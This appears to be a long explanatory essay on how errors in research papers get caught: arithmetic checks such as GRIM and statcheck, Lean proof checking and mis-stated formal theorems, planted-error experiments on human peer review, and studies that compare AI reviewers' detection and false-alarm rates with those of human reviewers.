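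Smaller trials also provide more evidence about false alarms than about missed errors. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported a mistake in five, including one of his own, and he checked all five reports and found them correct. He could not know how many mistakes it had missed in the other papers. The economist Alexis Akira Toda could test for missed errors because he began with four published economic theory papers that he knew to be wrong. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), ChatGPT Pro occasionally constructed counterexamples, but no model located a true error without substantial guidance from him. Four papers is a very small sample, and the models predate the one in Gehrunger's study.

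### Numbers that cannot be right

In empirical research, simple arithmetic can serve as a counterexample. The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017, relies on the fact that whole numbers add up to a whole number. Suppose 17 people rate their mood from 1 to 7 and a paper gives the mean as 3.48. Their ratings would have to add up to about 17 × 3.48 = 59.16, and the nearest whole numbers are 59 and 60. But 59/17 rounds to 3.47 and 60/17 to 3.53, so no set of 17 whole-number ratings has a mean of 3.48. A reader can establish this without seeing the data.

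With 17 people, only 17 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings can occur, so the test would catch about 83% of means that were wrong at random. It catches fewer errors as the sample grows, and none once the sample reaches 100 people, because every two-decimal mean is then possible. The test also can't show why an impossible mean was reported. The author may have mistyped a digit, forgotten to mention that one person skipped the question, or invented the number.

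Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 psychology articles, and about half contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received them for nine. All nine contained at least one reporting error.

The program statcheck automates a similar check on significance tests. A psychologist might report "t(28) = 1.80, p = .04". The first two numbers determine the third, which should be .08 for an ordinary two-sided test and so is not below the usual 5% threshold. In 2016, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues reported running the program on more than 250,000 p-values published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. Half the articles with such tests had at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic, and one in eight had a mismatch that may have changed the conclusion. These serious mismatches were more common among results reported as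 significant, as one would expect if researchers double-check disappointing results more often than welcome ones. But .04 would be correct if the psychologist had run a one-sided test, so a person still has to read the passage.

GRIM and statcheck each apply one fixed rule to numbers in a standard format, while language models can look for inconsistencies that nobody has written a rule for. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objectively checkable mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries, in published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the alleged mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. One allegation in six was false, which would be too many if the allegations were accepted without review, but when a reader checks them, a false allegation only takes up some of the reader's time.

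### How a proof checker works

A counterexample search cannot expose a wrong proof of a true theorem, because no counterexample exists. A reader can check an error that a critic alleges, but if the critic reports no errors, the reader can only trust the critic or go through the proof themselves. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture about two ways of constructing a basis. One AI checker found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but the first checker then found another error that broke the proof.

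Proof checkers verify proofs by calculation, so no one has to take a proof on trust. In Lean, the proof checker most widely used by mathematicians, someone first writes the theorem as a formal statement in a programming language. They then write a formal proof, which must justify every step from the definitions, a few axioms and results that already have formal proofs. For instance, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A comparatively small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that the pieces of the proof fit together, much as an ordinary programming language rejects adding a number to a name.

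The kernel checks a proof in the same way whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or random typing, so a user has to trust the kernel but not the author. The kernel can have faults too, and Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false result through. Checking the same proof with separately written software guards against such faults.

Writing a machine-checked proof used to be laborious, because informal proofs leave out many steps that a specialist can fill in. AI agents now do much of this work. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which it describes in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple ones roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The theorem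 shows that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

The agents could not leave gaps in a proof, so the work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized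 in Lean*, describe reaching it by another route. The specialists had therefore been right to believe the classification, even though its published proof contained errors.

### What the formal statement means

The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement, but it can't establish that this statement is the theorem somebody claimed. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

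That slip is harmless, since nobody will be able to prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If its conditions contradict one another, for example, the theorem can be proved but applies to nothing.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three within a day because of errors. None of the three had Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the Lean theorem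 was the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have thought so.

To be sure that the classification of finite simple groups is stated correctly, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that they are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and so unprovable. This reasoning is good but incomplete, because it would not expose a definition so loose that it admitted extra groups, since a list that is too long is easier to prove complete.

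The same gap affects criticism. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that its AI had translated into Lean, with notes on apparent errors in the originals. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a report on the Czech site Root.cz, says that the collection contains 25,031 papers and that about 4% of them have an allegedly refuted main result. In one paper, published in a journal in 2025, certain averages are supposed to approach one, but in the AI's counterexample their real part stays at one half. Lean guarantees that such a counterexample refutes the formal statement, but the AI may have mistranslated the paper, overlooked a condition or used an old version. Google DeepMind warns that people still need to verify the translations.

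An author can often do that quickly. The computer scientist Zeilberger (2026) found one of his own papers in the collection, with a note that identified a faulty step in the proof of a lemma and supplied an easy fix. He agreed at once that the step was wrong. He suspects the journal's referees read the passage a little too fast because they believed the lemma, which was true.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to relying on machine-checked proofs at all. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing, generalizing and using it, and that a flood of unreadable proofs will exhaust the attention this requires. The argument is hard to sustain for logical errors, since the faulty proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem stayed in the literature through decades of such reading. It is stronger when applied to meaning, because only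 someone who understands a subject can tell whether a definition captures the intended idea. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examines ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 and concludes that they left people less to read than before, but that very few people could read it. OpenAI had not recruited those people, and according to its own records another model did the checking instead.

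## Human peer review and how many errors it catches

Few papers come with a machine-checked proof, and most make claims about the world that cannot be proved mathematically. Journals and conferences therefore ask specialists to read each manuscript before deciding whether to publish it.

### From submission to decision

When a manuscript arrives at a journal, an editor either rejects it straight away or sends it to reviewers, usually two or three people who know the subject or its methods. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) advises reviewers to read the paper quickly to learn what question it asks, then slowly to look for flaws. The manuscript's authors must resolve major flaws before the journal can consider publication, but may ignore minor ones. Each reviewer writes a report for the authors and can add confidential remarks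 for the editor, such as suspicions of misconduct. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a revised version.

Conferences review thousands of papers at once. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, three or more reviewers usually score each paper, the authors reply, and the reviewers discuss it. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, recommends a decision, and more senior organisers decide which papers to accept.

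Reviewers see little more than later readers will. The commentary *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that they seldom have the data or the code, so they cannot check the most important parts of an analysis, and would not have time to anyway. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial at the medical journal *BMJ* in which reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the 2021 NeurIPS review form, which allowed reviewers to say they were "fairly confident" in an assessment without having checked the mathematics carefully.

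Peer review filters papers, so that readers can spend their time on the better ones, and improves the papers that get through. Finding errors helps with both, but an editor may also reject a sound paper because it is dull. Del Mar and Hoffmann cite a survey about reports of medical trials in which reviewers ranked looking for bias and checking that the conclusions fit the results among their most important tasks. Editors ranked these much lower. They mainly wanted to know whether the reviewer recommended publication and whether the topic was important.

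### Experiments with planted errors

The simplest way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to insert known errors into a paper. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. On average, the reviewers found two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number found.

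The largest experiment of this kind also took place at the *BMJ*. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes how 607 reviewers were each to receive three papers over several months. Each paper reported a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people to treatments by chance so that the groups are alike in other respects. The team disguised the origin of published reports and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They chose trials of medical records and communication, which a reviewer from any branch of medicine could follow.

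Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a detection rate of about 30%. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, reports that they found only about one of the five minor errors. The major error they caught most often was biased randomisation, a way of assigning people to groups that could have made the groups differ systematically. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to catch most major errors, especially those concerning the context of a study.

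These averages probably understate what reviewers can find. Some may have stopped once they had enough to recommend rejection, and Del Mar and Hoffmann advise reviewers to stop when they find a fatal flaw. A reviewer who followed this advice might report one error out of nine and still keep a bad paper out of the journal. But this can't explain the low counts among reviewers who didn't recommend rejection, and they found fewer errors than the rest. Among reviewers with no special training, about a quarter did not recommend rejecting the second paper, although the researchers thought it should clearly be rejected.

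The reviewers also knew they were in a study, which could have made them more careful or less. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the errors authors make themselves. Neither experiment reported a false alarm rate. Researchers have since used planted errors to test AI reviewers.

How many errors a reviewer finds can also depend on a paper's conclusion. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. Each received one of two versions of a trial report, identical except that in one the treatment worked and in the other it made no difference. Reviewers of the positive version found fewer errors, gave the identical methods higher scores and were more likely to recommend publication. Registered reports avoid this problem because reviewers judge the methods before there are any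 results.

### Attempts to make reviewers better

In a survey that Patel (2014) cites in *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*, 68% of reviewers thought that formal training would help. The *BMJ* experiment tested this. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received materials to study at home, and a third received no training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, report the results for major errors:

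| Training | Found in second paper, 2–3 months later | Found in third paper, about six months after that |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 2.96 of 9 | 3.18 of 9 |
| Home study | 3.14 of 9 | 3.37 of 9 |
| None | 2.13 of 9 | 2.71 of 9 |

The difference in the third paper was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' earlier scores and for multiple comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of a 2023 review of ten trials, describes what appear to be the same results as a slight improvement. Trained reviewers found on average about half an error more than untrained reviewers, and still missed nearly six of the nine errors. Four-fifths of those who assessed the workshop had expected their reviews to improve.

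Other general remedies have done little better. Bruce and colleagues collected 22 randomised trials of ways to improve peer review in medicine. Hiding the authors' identities did not improve reviewers' reports. Telling reviewers that their names would be revealed improved the reports slightly, but also made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection. According to Cochrane, emails reminding reviewers to consult a checklist probably have little or no effect on how completely authors report their work.

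A particular check may be more effective when given to someone who has nothing else to do. For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 junior researchers, mostly doctors, who had never reviewed a trial report. After online training, each examined one manuscript with a tool that took them through eight parts of CONSORT, a standard checklist of what such a report should contain. They also checked whether the trial's primary outcome, the main result it set out to measure, matched the one registered in advance. The researchers then compared both these answers and the existing reports by the journals' own reviewers with the judgement of two experts.

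| | Journals' own reviewers | Junior researchers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: detection rate | 20% | 86% |
| Incomplete reporting: false alarm rate | 23% | 39% |
| Changed primary outcome: detection rate | 11% | 61% |
| Changed primary outcome: false alarm rate | 2% | 23% |

The journals' reviewers queried complete parts of a report about as often as incomplete ones, so their queries did not indicate whether anything was missing. The junior researchers did much better overall, but on some items they flagged almost everything. For the reporting of harms, for example, they flagged 97% of the incomplete accounts and 92% of the complete ones.

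The comparison favours the junior researchers, because nobody had specifically asked the journals' reviewers to make these checks, and they also had the rest of the paper to assess. It doesn't show that a novice is a better critic of a study's design. The figures for changed outcomes are still troubling for anyone who relies on preregistration. The primary outcome had been changed in 36 of these 119 manuscripts, and the journals' reviewers noticed four of these changes.

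### Whether other reviewers would decide the same

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two committees, neither of which saw the other's reviews. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the results. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
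| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, mostly because they both rejected the majority. A paper accepted by one committee had only an even chance of being accepted by the other. If both committees in 2021 had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 35% of papers instead of 23%, and each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. Peer review therefore did better than a lottery, but for a paper near the borderline the decision depended heavily on who reviewed it. For 24 papers, the members of each committee all agreed with one another, but the two committees reached opposite decisions.

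Such an experiment requires reviewing hundreds of papers twice, so *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates the disagreement from public scores instead. It estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of the papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. The rate showed no robust trend, although submissions grew 24-fold. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the method underestimated the disagreement in the 2021 experiment.

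None of this shows what share of errors reviewers catch. In the experiment, two committees that both overlook a broken proof and accept the paper count as agreeing, while two that find the same flaws but weigh them differently may count as disagreeing. After adjusting for how generously each reviewer marks, Cortes and Lawrence attribute half the variation in scores to opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. They also warn that consistent decisions are not necessarily correct, since two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly.

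Some of the disagreement in 2021 came from missed errors. The organisers asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the disputed papers and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered a flaw in each to be fatal. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Several reviewers catch more errors between them when they tend to miss different ones.

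Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with the papers' later citations. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers, but among 680 rejected papers that they traced to later publication, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. However, accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Citations also measure influence, which a mistaken paper can have too.

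### Deterrence and revision

Peer review could be worthwhile even if reviewers miss most errors, because authors who expect specialists to read their work may take more care over it or hold back work they know to be weak. This effect is plausible but hard to test, since nearly all authors who write for journals expect review. The trials that Bruce and colleagues collected could not measure it because they began with existing manuscripts.

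A reviewer who catches 30% of major errors gives a careful author some reason to check again. But the consequences of being caught are often modest, because an author can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. Reviewers who never ask to see the data deter fabrication even less.

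There is better evidence that revision improves papers. In two trials, a Spanish medical journal randomly assigned some manuscripts to an additional reviewer with statistical expertise. Bruce and colleagues report that the final versions of those papers scored 0.58 standard deviations higher for quality, a moderate improvement. The trials included only 105 manuscripts in total, and they compared extra review with ordinary review rather than with none. The scale also measured how fully and clearly authors described their research, so a clear description of a flawed study would score well. Fuller descriptions still help later critics, who cannot object to a method that a paper leaves out.

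In 2014, Sally Hopewell and colleagues compared submitted and published versions of trial reports to study ordinary revision. Reviewers had requested relatively few changes and had missed important gaps in the reporting. Most of the changes they requested were improvements. In 27 cases the authors added or clarified details of randomisation and blinding, and in 27 they toned down their conclusions. But in 15 cases reviewers' requests made the paper worse, for instance by leading authors to add unplanned analyses.

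## AI systems as reviewers of manuscripts

An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools, that writes a criticism of a manuscript. It works in minutes and usually costs very little. In tests with planted errors, AI reviewers have caught between a few per cent and nearly all of the errors. Much of that variation comes from the researchers' choice of models and errors. Editors also need to know how often an AI reviewer objects to sound work, but few of the tests measure this.

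### From a single prompt to an agent

The simplest AI reviewer is a language model given a paper and a one-sentence request for a referee report. It works only from the manuscript and what it learnt in training, because it cannot run the paper's code or look up cited articles. A longer prompt can list problems to look for, such as mismatched totals or conclusions that go beyond what the results support.

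An AI agent can check possible errors before it reports them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SKEPTHICAL that divides the work among four modules. One retrieves the papers a manuscript cites and checks whether they support the claims they are cited for. Another tests equations with computer algebra, which can show that two expressions are not equal or that the two sides of an equation have different units. A third writes Python code to check whether the manuscript's numbers are consistent. The fourth looks for general problems by merging reports from models made by different companies.

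*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer sequence of steps that the AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on AI, used for its 2026 papers. The system first converts each PDF into text. Then, in five stages, it looks for faults in the paper's story (how it sets up its problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model can run code when assessing evaluations and correctness, and can search the web for earlier work when assessing significance. It combines its findings into a draft review, checks the draft for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and revises it. Another automated check follows, and a person inspects the problems it flags.

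To measure what these steps add, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. Their method was similar to that of FLAWS, a 2025 benchmark limited to technical errors. A single prompt caught 43% of the planted errors, and the full system caught 64%. The gain was largest for faults in the story, where detection rose from 35% to 67%.

Extra steps also create more chances to drop an error that has already been found. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of significance errors, but only 45% appeared in the final review. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes the same failure in another system, which sometimes recorded an error in its working notes and then left it out of its report.

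### Planted errors

In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California released a study that gave 15 language models the manuscripts from the *BMJ* experiment with 607 human reviewers. The models found between 53% and 96% of the planted errors, while the human reviewers found about 27%, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* The human figure seems to cover all fourteen errors in each paper, not just the major ones, of which the reviewers caught about 30%.

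The old manuscripts might have been in the models' training data. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that the team therefore made a second set, with the same fourteen types of error, from randomised trials published in 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, found 99% of the errors in the newer papers, so having seen the old manuscripts does not explain its success. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes on average to review a paper, whereas reviewers in an earlier *BMJ* trial took almost two hours.

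Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, decided which errors each review had caught. They marked the reviews against a fixed answer key, without knowing who had written them. This makes it less worrying that they come from the same company as the winner than if they had been choosing the review they liked best.

Other tests have produced lower scores. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, all posted after the models' training data ended. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. A subtle one might be a wrong sign on a minor term in an equation, and a blatant one might be a set of percentages that add up to more than 100. They gave three models the astrophysics papers with either a one-sentence prompt or 978 lines of instructions:

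| Model | Errors caught with one sentence | Errors caught with 978 lines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The choice of model made the largest difference to how many errors were caught. Detailed instructions helped the two weaker models a great deal but hardly changed the strongest model's results. Gemini with a short prompt missed nearly nine errors in ten, while GPT-5.5 caught most of the errors in the same papers. Conclusions about AI reviewers drawn from only one of these tests would therefore have depended heavily on which one was run.

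Tools helped when they gave a model something it lacked. When Claude Opus 4.7 ran inside Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, its detection rate with the long instructions rose from 53% to 61%. The rate rose from 79% to 91% for numerical errors and from 55% to 71% for mathematical ones. SKEPTHICAL, which always retrieves the cited papers, caught 47% of the false statements about astrophysics citations, while no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning, however, SKEPTHICAL caught 53% of such errors, while three systems that were not required to retrieve anything caught 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models know the machine learning literature better than the astrophysics literature.

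Training a model on old reviews did not make up for a lack of general ability. Two small models that developers had tuned for reviewing machine learning papers caught less than 3% of the errors, even in that field. Other studies with small or older models also report low rates. *ProReviewer* tested several systems on 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best system caught 27% of the errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that two models caught 12% of 145 errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22% when told to verify the paper. A paper with pessimistic results, even one from 2026, may therefore have tested a model that nobody would now choose for reviewing.

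### Which errors the researchers plant

How many errors a reviewer catches depends on the difficulty of the errors as well as the quality of the reviewer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models caught his first batch too easily for the test to be useful, so he made it harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. For example, he removed the sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated. On the final version, GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service that cost about $50 a paper, caught 57, and the worst system caught 30.

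All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported every measure and every exclusion. A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing parts of a paper, but to find an omission the reviewer has to know what should be there and ask for it. Failing to catch omissions is a serious weakness because selective reporting usually takes that form.

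Litvak's result is therefore compatible with Rust's. The same models that scored 71 or less on his final test would have scored close to 100 on his first. The *BMJ* errors included well-known faults such as biased randomisation, and the newer set had the same types. Rust's team also tested more recent models. An editor of medical trials can learn a good deal from a 99% detection rate on those fourteen types, but cannot assume the same rate for errors in general.

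Planted errors may also look different from the mistakes authors make. In a test described in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers inserted contradictions into papers, and human raters judged that 34% of them did not flow naturally in the surrounding text, which should have made them easier to spot. The basic review system still caught 6% of the contradictions, and a version that used Claude Sonnet 4 and read the papers in full caught 16%.

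Zhang and Abernethy (2025) avoided the problem by using papers that had been withdrawn from arXiv, which contain real mistakes. OpenAI's o3 did best among the models they tried. But people had already found those mistakes, and the ones nobody has noticed are probably harder to find. Toda's trial with flawed economics papers also suggests this, since the models needed a good deal of guidance. The ideal test would use a random sample of all the errors in the literature, but nobody has a list of them to sample from, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers.

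### What false alarms cost

A reviewer can catch more errors by making more comments. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments and caught 52. An author would have to read about 70 comments per paper from GPT-5.5 and 23 from Claude. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were right, but some must have been, because the papers already had faults before he added any.

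Suppose an editor uses an AI reviewer to screen 1,000 papers, of which 100 have a serious flaw. The reviewer flags 90% of the flawed papers but also wrongly flags 50% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound papers | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 540 flagged papers, or 17%, are flawed, so the editor would have to investigate six papers on average to find one with a serious flaw. If the AI reviewer caught all 100 flawed papers, the share of flagged papers that are flawed would rise only to 18%. But if it kept the 90% detection rate and wrongly flagged only 5% of the sound papers, it would flag 135 papers, and two-thirds of them would be flawed.

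Even with the high false alarm rate, a pass from the AI reviewer is useful. Of the 460 papers that it passes, 10 are flawed, or about 2%, compared with 10% of all the papers. An editor short of human reviewers could reasonably give those 460 a lighter check for the kinds of flaw that the AI reviewer is good at finding. Rejecting the other 540 without further inquiry would be a serious mistake, because 450 of them are sound.

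Zubeldia and colleagues did measure false alarms, by having the systems review unaltered copies of the preprints. Models and computer programs then checked each definite criticism. For most systems, fewer than 10% of these criticisms were false, and criticisms of the mathematics were the main source of mistakes. The editor in the example, however, needs to know how many papers would receive a false criticism. If one criticism in ten is false and each review contains ten, about 65% of papers (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would receive at least one, assuming that the mistakes are independent.

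Judging which papers are sound is also hard, because most of the false theorems that the MathArena team found in mathematics papers needed only a small repair. An AI reviewer that flagged all those papers would be right about each one, but it would not help an editor choose between them unless it could also tell serious errors from trivial ones.

The harm from an AI reviewer's mistaken objection depends on who receives it. Authors who run the reviewer on their own draft know the work and can often dismiss the objection in a minute. An editor may have to ask a specialist. If the journal passes the objection on without checking it, the authors have to defend themselves against a mistake.

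### Forty-five scientists assess the criticisms

Judging whether a criticism is right and whether it matters requires knowledge of the field. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. All the papers had appeared in *Nature* or its sister journals, which had also published the original human reviews. Three AI agents reviewed the manuscripts as they stood before peer review. The agents could open the supplementary files and the authors' code, run programs and search the web, but the team blocked the publishers' sites so that the agents could not find the published papers or their reviews.

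A scientist in the relevant subfield first decided whether each criticism was correct and clear. If it was, the scientist rated its significance and then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The last column shows the share of criticisms that met the highest standard on all three counts.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
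| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but their correct points tended to be more important. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human.

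Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to make no more than five criticisms, while the human reviewers could make as many as they liked. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter standard for the AI, but it may also have helped the AI reviewers, because it gave them a good reason to leave out typing errors. Across the scientists' ratings, 544 of the top-rated humans' criticisms met the full standard, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's. An author would have received about twice as much good advice from the best human reviewer, along with more unimportant criticisms. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the top-rated human 49% of the time.

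The lead also depends on the rating of significance, the most subjective of the three. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% on how significant it was.

The scientists' written comments explain what went wrong. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviewers into 16 recurring weaknesses, and the five most common accounted for nearly three-quarters of the complaints:

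| Weakness | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Ignoring what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Harsh demands, or demands beyond the paper's scope | 46 |
| Calling something missing when the paper contains it | 37 |
| Repeating the other AI reviewers' points | 28 |
| Vague or long-winded comments | 24 |

An example of the first concerned a particle physics paper from CERN. GPT-5.2 objected that the collaboration had not published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. This was true, but the collaboration keeps such material internally, and nobody in the field expects to see it in a paper. The scientist who rated the criticism called it irrelevant. The objection would not have helped the researchers, since they couldn't change the laboratory's policy for a single paper. One could still defend it with Longino's argument that people who share an assumption need outsiders to question it.

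The third weakness has no such defence. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper included the correction, with its own equation and seven lines of explanation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the summaries that agents make when they have read more than the model can hold at once, because these summaries leave out details.

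The AI reviewers did best on laborious work. The scientists praised their attention to statistics and methods in 45 comments and their reading of the authors' code in 28. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's code with its equations and showed that a reader could not tell which of two formulas the authors had used. No other reviewer of that paper had checked this. The scientist who did the rating admitted to not regularly reading code because it would take too much time.

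Kim and colleagues later used AI raters to evaluate newer models. These raters agreed with the scientists about as well as the scientists agreed with one another. With a limit of five criticisms, 94% of GPT-5.4's points met the full standard, but it raised only 27% of the good points that human reviewers had made. With a limit of fifteen, it raised 42% of those points, still less than half, and the share of its criticisms that met the standard did not fall.

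### Which review is better?

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared whole AI reviews with strong human ones. Their 124 manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on a draft before its author submits it to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the experts' instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search.

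The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that GPT-5.5 chose the AI review every time.

An AI judge might favour AI reviews for their style, so King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their advantage. King and Worthington also asked three former journal editors to judge ten of the pairs without knowing that an AI had written one review in each. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, although ten pairs is a small sample and the three judgements of each pair are not independent. The AI reviews also contained about a third as many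 incorrect claims about the manuscripts as the human reviews, and they cited no invented sources.

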